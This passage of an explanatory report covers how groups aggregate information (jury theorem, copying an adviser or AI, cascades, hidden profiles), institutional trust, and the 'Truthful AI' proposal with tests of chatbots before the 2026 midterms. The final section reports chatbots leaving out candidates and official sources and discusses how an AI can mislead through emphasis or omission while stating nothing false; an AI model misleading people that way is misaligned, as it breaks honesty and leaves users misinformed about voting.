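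## Can a group of better-informed people decide worse?

After accurate information changes people's votes, the group still has to combine them into one decision, which is the seventh step in the lead pipes example. A group can get worse at this even as every member becomes better informed. The usual reason is correlated errors, which are mistakes people share because they rely on the same source or on each other.

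### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how far to trust a majority. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability $p$, which is above one half. The voters are also independent, meaning that whether one of them is right has no bearing on whether another is. For an odd number of voters $n$, the chance that the majority is right is

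$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every $k$ large enough for a majority. If three voters are each right 60 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. As the number of voters grows, this figure rises towards 100 percent.

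| Each voter is right | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 55% of the time | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 40% of the time | 25% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

The table contains perhaps the best theoretical argument for the information deficit model. If 101 voters share a misperception and each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 2 percent of the time. Information that raised each voter's accuracy to 55 percent would raise the majority's to 84 percent. But the argument holds only if the voters' remaining mistakes are independent.

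Votes cast by secret ballot may still not be independent. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people who never meet may have relied on the same evidence, and misleading evidence makes all of them more likely to err at once. Suppose everyone in a town relies on one kind of laboratory report, which misleads its readers one time in ten. The town will be right only about nine times in ten, however many people vote.

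### When everyone copies one adviser

Suppose the 101 voters, who are each right 60 percent of the time, get an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time. Any one of them would do better by copying the adviser. But if they all do, the majority is right only when the adviser is, so its accuracy falls from 98 to 80 percent even though every voter has become more accurate.

Much less copying is enough to do most of the damage. In this table, each voter copies the adviser with the probability on the left and otherwise votes independently:

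| Chance that each voter copies | Each voter is right | The majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 62% | 96% |
| 20% | 64% | 87% |
| 30% | 66% | 81% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

When the adviser is wrong, only voters who ignore the advice can be right. If a share $c$ of voters copy, the expected share of correct votes is then $(1-c)p$, which falls below one half when

$$c > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

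The threshold is about 17 percent for voters who are right 60 percent of the time, and only 9 percent for voters who are right 55 percent of the time. *Are good leaders truly good?* (Cato and Inoue, 2022) also uses the 9 percent figure. Above the threshold, a large electorate makes the same mistakes as its adviser.

An ordinary survey could not detect such a small amount of copying. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the adviser is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the copying rate, which is only about 0.008 when voters copy 9 percent of the time. Independence can also matter more than ability, according to a formula in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) that compares the two. For example, the members of a group might favour the right option over any wrong one by 50 percentage points when deciding alone, but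 follow a leader 20 percent of the time. Reducing how often they follow the leader to about 15 percent would improve the group's worst-case accuracy as much as raising their margin to 60 points.

Cato and Inoue's main result is that copying can be rational. In their model, voters know how accurate the adviser is and reason by Bayes' rule. If the adviser is more accurate than they are, each voter follows the advice even when their own evidence points the other way, and the group is never more accurate than the adviser. If the adviser is less accurate, everyone ignores the advice and the jury theorem applies. A large group may therefore do better with a bad adviser than with a good one. The result assumes that each voter chooses the option they think is right. A voter who cared only about the group's decision would have a reason to vote on their own evidence, because many others are already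 voting with the adviser.

The same arithmetic applies when everyone in a population asks one AI system which option is correct and votes accordingly. The majority will be as accurate as the AI, which may be an improvement. In the town of 101, copying the AI is better than voting independently if the AI is right more than 98 percent of the time. Small groups can benefit from copying a less accurate AI. If it is right 80 percent of the time, 15 voters do better to copy it, but 17 do better to vote independently. Copying is much better if most voters hold the same misperception, as in the bottom row of the first table.

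Real voters are not independent, because they read the same newspapers and listen to the same politicians. The AI's effect should therefore be judged against how well these voters would decide without it, which could be much worse than 98 percent. Voters can also consult an AI without copying it. If the AI's errors are independent of the voters', the most accurate rule weights each opinion by the logarithm of its odds of being right. An AI that is right 80 percent of the time should then get $\ln 4 / \ln 1.5$, or about 3.4 times the weight of one voter, whereas it determines all 101 votes if everyone copies it.

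### Information cascades

People can also lose their independence without an adviser, by watching each other. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this produces an information cascade, in which people sensibly ignore their own evidence and follow those who chose before them. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year.

Suppose residents announce in turn whether the town should replace its pipes, and each has private evidence that is right 60 percent of the time. Ann's evidence favours keeping the pipes, so she says "keep". Bob's evidence does too, so he says the same. Carol's evidence favours replacing them, but Ann and Bob seem to have two pieces of evidence against her one, so she also says "keep". Dan can work out that Carol would have said this whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her. He is therefore in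 the same position as Carol and also says "keep", as does everyone after him. The group uses only Ann's and Bob's evidence, even if a hundred other people have good evidence for replacing the pipes.

If we assume that Bob would have tossed a coin had his evidence conflicted with Ann's, then Ann and Bob both choose correctly 48 percent of the time and both choose wrongly 28 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, their choices cancel out and Carol starts afresh. The eventual cascade is right with probability $0.48 / (0.48 + 0.28)$, or 63 percent. A simultaneous secret vote by the same people would be right 98 percent of the time.

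Cascades are fragile because so little evidence supports them. If the laboratory publishes a reliable test after everyone has followed Ann and Bob, the result can easily reverse the trend. Accurate public information is therefore a good remedy for a mistaken cascade, although a weak public statement made before Ann speaks could start one. In 1997, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in experiments with students, including some that settled on the wrong answer. In later experiments, people relied on their own evidence more than the theory predicts, which makes real cascades less common and less stable.

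### Hidden profiles

Discussion could solve this problem if Carol told the others what her evidence was. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups pool what their members know. Groups of four students read about three imaginary candidates for student president and then chose one together. The facts as a whole favoured candidate A, and when every member had read all of them, 83 percent of groups chose A.

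In other groups, the researchers divided the facts so that each member saw only some of A's strengths and only some of rival candidate B's weaknesses. Each member's own facts made B look better, but the four together had enough information to see that A was best. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Only 24 percent of these groups chose A, and most chose B.

Stasser and Titus later gave a simple explanation, based on how many people are able to bring up a fact. If each member mentions any fact they know with probability $m$, a fact known to all four comes up with probability

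$$1 - (1-m)^4$$

If each member independently has a 30 percent chance of mentioning a fact they know ($m = 0.3$), a fact known to four members comes up 76 percent of the time, while a fact known to only one comes up 30 percent of the time. Members also often arrive with a preference and argue for it, and a group whose members all prefer the same option may see little to discuss. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 studies and found that groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members had all the facts.

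These experiments suggest that an accurate but incomplete briefing could harm a group's decision. If an AI gives everyone in town the same ten accurate facts about the pipes, the meeting may spend its time on those ten, and the plumber who knows that the proposed contractor's pipes leaked in the next town may never bring it up. Nobody has shown this harm in the hidden profile experiments, in which giving everyone the full set of facts worked very well.

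Free discussion can also make groups less accurate. Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, had small groups vote on whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true, in some cases after an online chat. Chatting made groups more accurate on hard statements, which individuals tended to get wrong, and less accurate on easy ones. The jury theorem helps explain this. Independent voting already works well when most people are right, so talking is more likely to hurt than help. When most are wrong, talking lets the few who know better try to persuade the rest. More structured deliberation may keep more of this benefit.

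### Public information and the wish to match others

In 2002 the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed that more accurate public information can leave people worse off when they want to make similar choices. An investor, for example, cares about what a share is really worth but also about what other investors will pay for it.

In their model, everyone receives one public signal and one private signal about an unknown quantity. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let $\alpha$ be the precision of the public signal and $\beta$ that of each private signal. Someone who wanted only to be accurate would give the public signal a weight of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If matching other people makes up a share $r$ of what each person cares about, the weight becomes

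$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-r)\beta}$$

This is larger, because the public signal also helps people predict what others will do. If $r$ is 0.75 and the public signal is one eighth as precise as a private one, people give it a weight of 33 percent when it deserves 11. Its errors then affect everyone in the same direction. These are the average squared errors for $r = 0.75$, with the error from private signals alone set at 1:

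| Precision of the public signal compared with a private one | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No public signal | 1.00 |
| One eighth | 1.33 |
| One half | 1.00 |
| Equal | 0.68 |
| Four times | 0.22 |

The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the harmful cases are very unusual. Making the public signal slightly more precise does harm only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} < (2r-1)(1-r)$$

The right-hand side is never more than one eighth. The condition therefore holds only if people care more about matching each other than about being right, and each person's private information is more than eight times as precise as the public signal. Svensson thought this implausible for the announcements of central banks, which usually know at least as much about the economy as any individual. He also showed that a public signal at least as precise as a private one always leaves people better off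 than no public signal. His title described the original paper as "actually pro-transparency".

In the model, coordination also has no benefit for society, since one person's gain from matching the crowd is another's loss. When coordination is useful to society, as when a town must agree on one plan, public information is even more valuable. A chatbot would be a public signal if everyone knew that everyone else consulted it. By Svensson's condition, making it more accurate would do harm only if it were far less accurate than what each user already knew, although people might still give its mistakes too much weight.

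### Sharing evidence among like-minded people

In these models, groups go wrong because people ignore evidence or give too much weight to a single source. In *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) removed both problems to test whether truthful people who share actual evidence can still go wrong. They simulated crowds of 100 agents trying to learn whether the true state of the world is A or B, when it is in fact A. Each agent starts with one piece of evidence of known quality, which is right 59 percent of the time on average, so a large minority start out believing B.

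At each step, an agent receives evidence from another and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The researchers varied how much evidence agents share per exchange and how strongly they prefer partners with similar beliefs, a preference sociologists call homophily. Agents never lie or withhold evidence out of loyalty. They share their best evidence for each side in proportion to their confidence in that side, so an agent who is 80 percent confident in B and can share five pieces sends four for B and one for A.

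When agents could share a lot and mixed freely, they all came to believe in A. When they could share a lot but mostly met like-minded partners, they split into two confident groups. Agents whose first piece of evidence was misleading met others who had also been misled, collected more evidence for B and became surer of it. Limiting how much agents could share produced moderately accurate beliefs, whether or not they mostly met like-minded partners. When they did, their beliefs were more accurate than with unlimited sharing.

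Stein and colleagues conclude that designers of social media should consider limiting the flow of information. Their results support mixing different people together at least as strongly. Homophily, the tendency to connect with similar people, reduced the crowd's average progress towards the truth by more than extra sharing increased it. The crowd did best when people mixed freely and shared plenty of evidence. Even in the worst conditions, sharing evidence usually left the crowd somewhat better off than at the start.

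The agents are also not ideal reasoners, because they judge each piece of evidence correctly but make no allowance for how it reached them. A perfect reasoner who heard four arguments for B from someone convinced of B would ask which arguments that person had left out. The researchers found similar results when agents broadcast to many others at once or shared only evidence for their own side, but weaker results when the initial evidence was better. The model covers only questions with two possible answers. It is a thought experiment about how a crowd could fail and doesn't measure how often real crowds do.

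### Experiments with AI advisers

An experiment with real people gives more hope about what one accurate AI can do in a group. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated how strongly they believed statements on subjects such as immigration and inflation, saw three responses and could then change their ratings. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants, while in the treatment group, one came from an LLM that tailored its argument to the reader's likely tastes in news and style.

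Ratings moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on a five-point scale with the LLM and by 0.10 without it. (One table in the paper reverses these figures, apparently through a labelling mistake.) Participants could also choose whose answers to see in the next round. Seventy percent of the treatment group chose the LLM at least once, and the people they followed were more accurate than those the control group followed. So the LLM did not simply replace other people as a source, and it may have helped participants recognize who was worth listening to.

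But the researchers gave the LLM the correct answer every time. In terms of the jury theorem, the LLM was an adviser who is always right, so copying it was always best. The experiment shows that people in a small network will follow an accurate AI, which is an important part of the case for truthful AI. It does not test what happens to the group when the AI is wrong, and participants never had to decide together.

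Asking several AIs instead of one does little to reduce errors if they make the same mistakes. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers, all built on the same AI model, that identified which speakers at city council meetings were members of the public. They were right 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 percent of the time. A majority vote was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 94 percent expected if their errors had been independent. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that groups of three copies of one model were no more accurate after deliberating than when that model's independent estimates were pooled. This was true of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

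Users cannot easily tell whether agreement among AIs is evidence that they are right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a formula for how far to trust a unanimous panel. If five independent advisers are each right 70 percent of the time and all agree, the probability that they are right is 98.6 percent. If the five always give the same answer because they are copies of one system, the probability is still 70 percent. Disagreement is normal even in an excellent panel. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers dissent on 61 percent of questions.

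Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people respond to panels of AI advisers. In Japan, 348 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. After a first guess, they saw advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answer. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one in two of the three tasks. On income, for example, accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent. Five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over one in any task. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70 percent of the time, with explanations written by an LLM, so people might respond differently to the chatbots they use every day.

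Participants relied most on the advisers when they all agreed with one another. This usually helped, because unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones, but it made participants likely to be misled when the whole panel was wrong. In the income task with three advisers, participants whose first guess was correct kept it only 21 percent of the time when all three advisers contradicted them, compared with 60 percent when one of the three agreed with them.

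## How does trust in institutions decide which facts count?

In the voting models, everyone knows how accurate the adviser is, but real people have to guess. Hardly anyone in the town with lead pipes can test water, so the rest have to rely on the laboratory's results. They also rely on others for facts about unemployment, distant wars and vaccine trials. Whether such a fact affects a decision depends on whether people trust its source, and sometimes they have good reason not to.

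### Trust and trustworthiness

People trust a source if they rely on it, and the source is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the goal should be for people to trust reliable sources and not unreliable ones, rather than to increase trust for its own sake. The savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much. The Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* adds that nobody can obtain trust directly, because the other party decides whether to give it.

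Transparency may not restore trust, though many reformers hope it will. O'Neill's essay *A Point of View* explains that many people will never find the published information, will find it obscure, or will be unable to tell whether to trust it. The last problem is the hardest, since a resident who suspects the laboratory of inventing its results will also suspect the data it puts online. The essay suggests that conduct is better evidence of trustworthiness. A shop that accepts returns without question shows confidence in its goods, because the promise would be expensive if they were bad. A laboratory could similarly pay for a second test at another laboratory that the residents choose.

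### How an honest source can lose its audience

A surprising claim gives a reader some reason to doubt its source, as it gave the sceptic who read the study of gun bans. In 2006 the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro worked out how this doubt affects a news outlet's reputation and how the outlet is likely to respond.

Suppose a newspaper reports that the town's mayor took a bribe. Readers think there is a 50 percent chance that the paper is honest. An honest paper would run the story 90 percent of the time if the mayor was guilty and 10 percent of the time, by mistake, if the mayor was innocent. A dishonest paper wants the mayor out of office and would run the story either way. One reader admires the mayor and puts the chance of a bribe at 5 percent. After seeing the story, this reader should think that the paper is honest with probability

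$$\frac{0.5 \times (0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1)}{0.5 \times (0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1) + 0.5} = \frac{0.07}{0.57} \approx 12\%$$

A second reader already thought the mayor was probably corrupt. The last row of this table is for a story about a stranger, published the next day. Before seeing the story, both readers think it is 50 percent likely to be true, and a dishonest paper would again run it whether or not it is true.

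| | Admirer of the mayor | Critic of the mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bribe, before the story | 5% | 70% |
| Chance of a bribe, after the story | 8% | 80% |
| Chance that the paper is honest, before | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the paper is honest, after | 12% | 40% |
| Belief in the next day's story | 53% | 60% |

The admirer barely changes their opinion of the mayor but loses most of their trust in the newspaper. Neither reader has reasoned badly. But if the newspaper is honest, the admirer will now learn almost nothing from it, even about people they have no opinion of. Independent proof would restore most of the lost trust. If a court convicted the mayor, both readers should put the chance that the newspaper is honest at 47 percent.

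A news outlet has a reason to tell its customers what they already believe, because they will then think it more reliable. Gentzkow and Shapiro showed that such slanting can leave everyone worse off, including the outlet. They expected less slanting where readers eventually learn the truth, and thought that competition between separately owned outlets could also reduce it. Their model shows why O'Neill's distinction matters in practice, since an outlet may be popular with its readers because it no longer surprises them.

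Not all distrust is this reasonable. In Thaler's experiment, people trusted a source more merely because its message suited their politics.

### How much trust do institutions have?

In September 2025 a Gallup poll found that only 28 percent of US adults had at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media, compared with 68 percent in 1972, according to Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025). Another 36 percent had "not very much" and 34 percent had none at all, Fortune (2025) reports. The share with at least a fair amount of trust was 51 percent among Democrats, 27 percent among independents and 8 percent among Republicans. Semafor's *Americans’ trust in media hits new low, poll finds* (2025) notes that even Democrats and independents were at historic lows.

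Americans also have little trust in national government. In an earlier Gallup survey about parts of the political system, the only ones that more than half of adults trusted were their local government, their state government and the American people as a whole. The judicial branch was the only part that Republicans trusted more than Democrats did. The Supreme Court has a conservative majority, so some of this trust may depend on who is in charge.

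*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) found no country where average trust in scientists was low, which does not fit the common story of a general collapse in trust. The study surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023, using 12 questions about scientists' competence, honesty, good intentions and openness to other views. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. People were most confident of scientists' competence. 78 percent considered scientists qualified, 57 percent considered most of them honest, and only 42 percent thought that they pay attention to what others think.

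The political divide was also less widespread than American debates suggest. Conservatives trusted scientists less in the United States and several European countries. But Cologna and colleagues found no clear relation between trust and political views in most countries, and in parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted scientists more. The researchers suggest that what party leaders tell their supporters about scientists may matter more than ideology.

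The researchers also found no clear evidence that trust in scientists was higher in countries whose pupils did better on science tests or whose governments spent more on education. Within countries, people with a university education trusted scientists only slightly more than people without one. Both results count against the information deficit model's assumption that people who know more science will think better of it.

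The survey probably overstates trust in some poorer countries, because it was conducted almost entirely online, and in several countries only in English or French, so educated people were more likely to take part. Comparisons between countries are also rough, since statistical checks did not show that people everywhere used the answer scale in the same way. The survey was taken only once, so it cannot show whether trust has declined. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* cites research showing that trust in science and scientists fell in France, Italy and the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic. Trust in those countries may have fallen and still be moderately high.

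Averages can also hide a minority large enough to change a decision. If a tenth of a town refuses to believe any laboratory, their votes may defeat the new pipes in a close vote.

### *Nature* endorses a candidate

An experiment can show what makes trust rise or fall, which surveys cannot. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how learning of the endorsement affected people. In the summer of 2021, Zhang randomly assigned half of 4,260 Americans to read a summary of the endorsement, which criticized Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic, and the other half to read about the journal's new visual design.

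Among Trump supporters, the endorsement reduced confidence that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and confidence that it was unbiased by 0.63. The first drop is nearly three times the average effect that Walter and colleagues found political fact-checks to have on beliefs, though the two outcomes are hard to compare. Biden supporters became very slightly more confident that the journal was well informed.

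Zhang then offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, and let them choose the sources. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so people had a practical reason to want this information. In the control group, 37 percent of Trump supporters asked for the article from *Nature*. Among Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement, the figure was 14 percentage points lower. Reading about it also slightly reduced their trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, although most of those scientists had nothing to do with the endorsement.

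The endorsement did not detectably change anyone's view of which candidate was better at handling the pandemic or using science. Any average effect larger than about 0.12 standard deviations is unlikely.

The pattern fits the newspaper example. Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure it had endorsed someone. This suggests that the message did more than put people in a partisan mood, since a partisan mood alone should have affected both groups about equally. But Zhang measured trust minutes after people read the summary, so the loss may have faded later. Zhang also cites an earlier experiment in which scientists who argued for particular climate policies lost little or no credibility, so backing a candidate may damage trust more than backing a policy.

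### The Tuskegee disclosure

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of poor black men in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, most of whom had syphilis. Its doctors let the men believe they were being treated, withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure, and discouraged them from seeing other doctors. The Associated Press revealed the study in 1972. Its accurate report gave black Americans a sound reason to distrust the medical profession, including on matters where doctors were right.

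Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, tried to measure the consequences. They assumed that the news would affect people more the more they had in common with the victims, in race, sex and place of residence. They then compared how doctor visits changed after 1972 among people living near Tuskegee and far from it. In simplified form, their estimate is

$$(\text{change near} - \text{change far})_{\text{black men}} - (\text{change near} - \text{change far})_{\text{white men}}$$

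The first subtraction removes anything that affected black men everywhere, and the second removes anything that affected men of both races near Tuskegee. The researchers also repeated the comparison with black women in place of white men. They used data on people aged 45 to 74, who often need care for chronic conditions but can put it off.

For older black men, living one standard deviation closer to Tuskegee was associated with 1.29 fewer doctor visits a year relative to white men and 0.97 fewer relative to black women, a fall of 20 to 30 percent. Death rates also rose. Alsan and Wanamaker estimate that the disclosure of the Tuskegee syphilis study cut black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35 percent of the nearly four-year gap between black and white men in 1980.

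These estimates soon met objections. *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, doubted that the news would affect black men but not black women, since men and women presumably talked to each other about it. Alsan and Wanamaker had suggested that women trusted doctors more because they had more experience with them, for example in childbirth. The post also questioned the use of distance, since the places nearest to Tuskegee are all in the South. Alsan and Wanamaker had anticipated this and found similar results within the South alone. When they measured distance from other places instead of Tuskegee, at least 92 percent of those places gave smaller effects.

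The main challenge came from Kaestner's *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024), which reanalysed the data. Kaestner agrees that the Tuskegee study could plausibly have made black Americans distrust doctors, but concludes that the theory lacked support, the methods were faulty, and there is no credible evidence that the disclosure raised mortality. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Kaestner obtained the data on terms that forbid sharing them.

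The link to mistrust is also indirect. Alsan and Wanamaker measured mistrust with a 1998 survey, which cannot show what people thought before 1972. *Medical Mistrust*, a research review, traces the wariness of black Americans to mistreatment going back to slavery, so the disclosure may have added to existing distrust. It is reasonable to believe that the disclosure did some damage, but the 1.4-year estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

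### Misjudged or deserved?

Low trust in institutions has two common explanations. Some people think the public misjudges institutions that are mostly reliable, and that these institutions should explain better how they work and send messengers whom sceptical groups already trust. Others think institutions have earned distrust through error and partisanship, and should change their behaviour before asking anyone to believe them.

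Surveys cannot show which of these diagnoses is right, because they measure how much people trust a source, not whether it deserves that trust. If Democrats and Republicans have the same outlets in mind when Gallup asks about the mass media, at least one party must be judging them badly, but the poll results cannot show which one.

The *Nature* experiment gives some support to both. A Trump supporter could fairly conclude that the journal's editors preferred Biden and might not be neutral on political questions. But Trump supporters lowered their ratings of the journal's knowledge even more than their ratings of its impartiality, and some declined information on vaccines, which had little to do with the editors' choice of president. If the editors misjudged the two candidates' pandemic policies, they might misjudge vaccines too. But scientists who had endorsed nobody also lost trust, and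 it is hard to see what they did to deserve that.

The two remedies can conflict. An institution that publicizes its mistakes may lose trust it deserves if the public is already too suspicious. But if the suspicion is justified, hiding mistakes makes matters worse when they come out, as they did after 40 years in the Tuskegee syphilis study.

There is a good case for improving an institution's conduct before trying to persuade people to trust it. An institution controls its own behaviour, and improving it does little harm even if the public was wrong to distrust the institution. Persuading people to trust an unreliable institution can hurt them. Good conduct may also require little sacrifice. *Nature* would have lost little influence over the election by staying silent, since its endorsement changed hardly anyone's view of the candidates. Cologna and colleagues likewise advise scientists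 to listen more and to be more open about their data and funding, although their survey does not test whether this would raise trust.

### Keeping experts open to challenge

Someone still has to judge which sources are reliable, but the philosophical paper *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that nobody should have final authority over that judgment. Its argument starts from a circular problem in automated fact-checking. To know that a system is reliable, its designers must know that the claims it flags are misinformation. To know that, they need a reliable way to identify misinformation, which is what they were trying to build.

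Relying on expert consensus only partly solves this. Experts may agree because each found the evidence convincing, but dissenters sometimes go along with a conclusion for practical reasons once they have had a fair hearing, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the conclusion is true. A consensus can also change. The philosopher Peter Vickers has listed 30 scientific findings that should last, such as that the Sun is a star, but few political disputes are about facts like these.

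Experts can also trust each other's findings for reasons that other people can't use. A chemist can check how the laboratory handled its samples, but most residents have to rely on other signs, such as whether anyone took their concerns seriously. The paper therefore gives a large role to "knowledge intermediaries", the journalists, podcasters and civic groups who explain research to particular audiences and dispute each other's accounts. Under its proposal, AI systems could join them as one more fallible source but could not decide what others may publish. People would then have reason to trust a claim that had survived its critics' best objections.

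The paper's main example is the phrase "killer vaccine". European regulators received about one report of a death for every 100,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine, and the vaccine did not necessarily cause those deaths. The phrase therefore misleads people even though it may rest on accurate figures. A system that deletes the phrase does not explain this to frightened people, and makes it harder for critics to learn why people found it convincing.

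One objection is that open debate can fail when it matters most. The philosopher Ben Saunders holds that governments may temporarily censor vaccine misinformation during a pandemic. The paper replies that even well-meaning governments struggle to recognize when such an exception applies, and that they have spread false messages themselves.

The paper also raises an objection of its own, the "symmetry problem", which is that dishonest intermediaries can copy whatever honest ones do to win trust. It concludes that there is usually no neutral way to tell the two apart, and that pretending there is one is worse than admitting there isn't. This conclusion seems too pessimistic about claims that later events will test, like the charge against the mayor. It is more persuasive about disputes over values, or over causes that nobody can isolate.

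Open challenge also works only if people hear the challengers. They may not if they mostly meet others who agree with them, like some of the agents that Stein and colleagues simulated. If the sceptical residents chose a second laboratory themselves, they would be more likely to hear its result, and they could accept it without trusting the first laboratory. The second result would add much less if both laboratories used the same faulty equipment.

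## What is a truthful AI, and how accurate are chatbots now?

A chatbot is one more source whose reliability most people cannot check for themselves. In 2021 researchers, mostly at the University of Oxford, proposed holding AI systems to stricter standards of truth than those applied to people, with institutions to enforce them. Chatbots have become more accurate since then, but in tests before the US midterm elections of November 2026 they still gave many wrong or incomplete answers. Even a system that met the proposed standards could mislead people without stating anything false.

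### The proposal

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, distinguish truthful AI, which avoids stating falsehoods, from honest AI, which states only what it "believes". In their notation, for every statement $S$:

$$\text{Truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S) \qquad \text{Honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, report that Meta's model Muse Spark twice gave the date of the midterms as November 4, a day late. If the model "believed" that date, it was honest but not truthful.

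Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness as the target because outsiders can check a statement against the world, while nobody can reliably tell what an AI system "believes". Requiring only honesty would also reward convenient false beliefs. For example, a sales system that "believed" its product was the best on the market could say so and still count as honest.

No system can avoid every falsehood, so the proposed standard covers only negligent ones. A statement is negligent if it was unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognized this. Suppose an AI system selling hats says they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type. The statement is negligent if most other AI systems in the same trade would describe the hats more accurately. The standard would therefore become stricter as AI improved.

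The standard would penalize overconfidence on disputed questions. A system could say that minimum wages do not seem to reduce employment much in most places, and add that many people read the evidence differently, but it could not flatly state that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment.

Two kinds of institution would apply the standard. Certifiers would test a system before its release, and adjudicators would judge complaints about what it said after release. Certifiers would need very large tests, because a system that states one negligent falsehood per thousand answers could easily pass a small one. They would also need to make sure that the company released the system they had tested. Adjudicators would see real conversations, but only after a false statement had reached someone.

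### The benefits the researchers expected

Evans and colleagues expected truthful AI to help society in several ways, some of which depend on people making better decisions once they have true information:

| Expected benefit | How it would come about | Does it assume that true statements lead to better decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| A better-informed public | AI supplies accurate material to schools and the media | No, if knowledge itself is the benefit |
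| More trust and cooperation | People can show that what they claim is true | Partly, since people must also act on that trust |
| Better democratic decisions | Voters have true beliefs about candidates and policies | Yes, for collective decisions |
| Less fraud and propaganda | Swindlers cannot use truthful systems to lie, and truthful systems flag false posts | Partly, since a warning works only if people heed it |
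| Better science | Scientists can rely on AI reviews of research | Yes, for experts' decisions |
| Economic growth | The buyer of a used car can learn its true condition | Yes, for individual decisions |

The assumption is safest for the car buyer, who can act alone and loses money by ignoring the facts. It is weakest for voters, given the results of the trials that Dunning and colleagues coordinated. Evans and colleagues do add that voters must be able to trust politicians, institutions and each other, a condition that earlier versions of the information deficit model often lacked.

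### How true statements can mislead

Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to be "broadly" truthful, which includes not using true statements to mislead. They left this out of their standard because it is too vague to enforce. The standard does not depend on how listeners react, and it almost never requires a system to volunteer information. A system can therefore meet it while creating a false impression through what it emphasizes or omits.

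The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, published in August 2026 by a nonpartisan US organization, contains enough evidence for two opposite impressions. Its researchers put common questions about voting to ChatGPT and Google AI, first in the autumn of 2025 and again early in 2026. Here is one accurate summary:

Early in 2026, researchers checked 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google AI to common questions about voting and found no factual errors. A few months earlier, 7 to 8 percent of answers had contained errors.

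Here is another:

Early in 2026, researchers asked ChatGPT who was running for governor in three US states. Nearly nine in ten answers left out candidates. Most of ChatGPT's answers about voting did not mention the state's official election website.

A person might rely on a chatbot to prepare for an election after reading only the first summary, but would probably look elsewhere after reading only the second. An adjudicator of negligent falsehoods could not object to either summary.

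The first summary also omits that at least 79 of the 402 answers were only lists of links. Around February 2, Google AI stopped writing explanations in reply to many election questions and began listing websites instead. A list of links cannot give the wrong registration deadline, but these lists no longer identified the official source for voters. Evans and colleagues recognize the extreme case of this problem, in which a system is perfectly truthful because it makes no statements at all.

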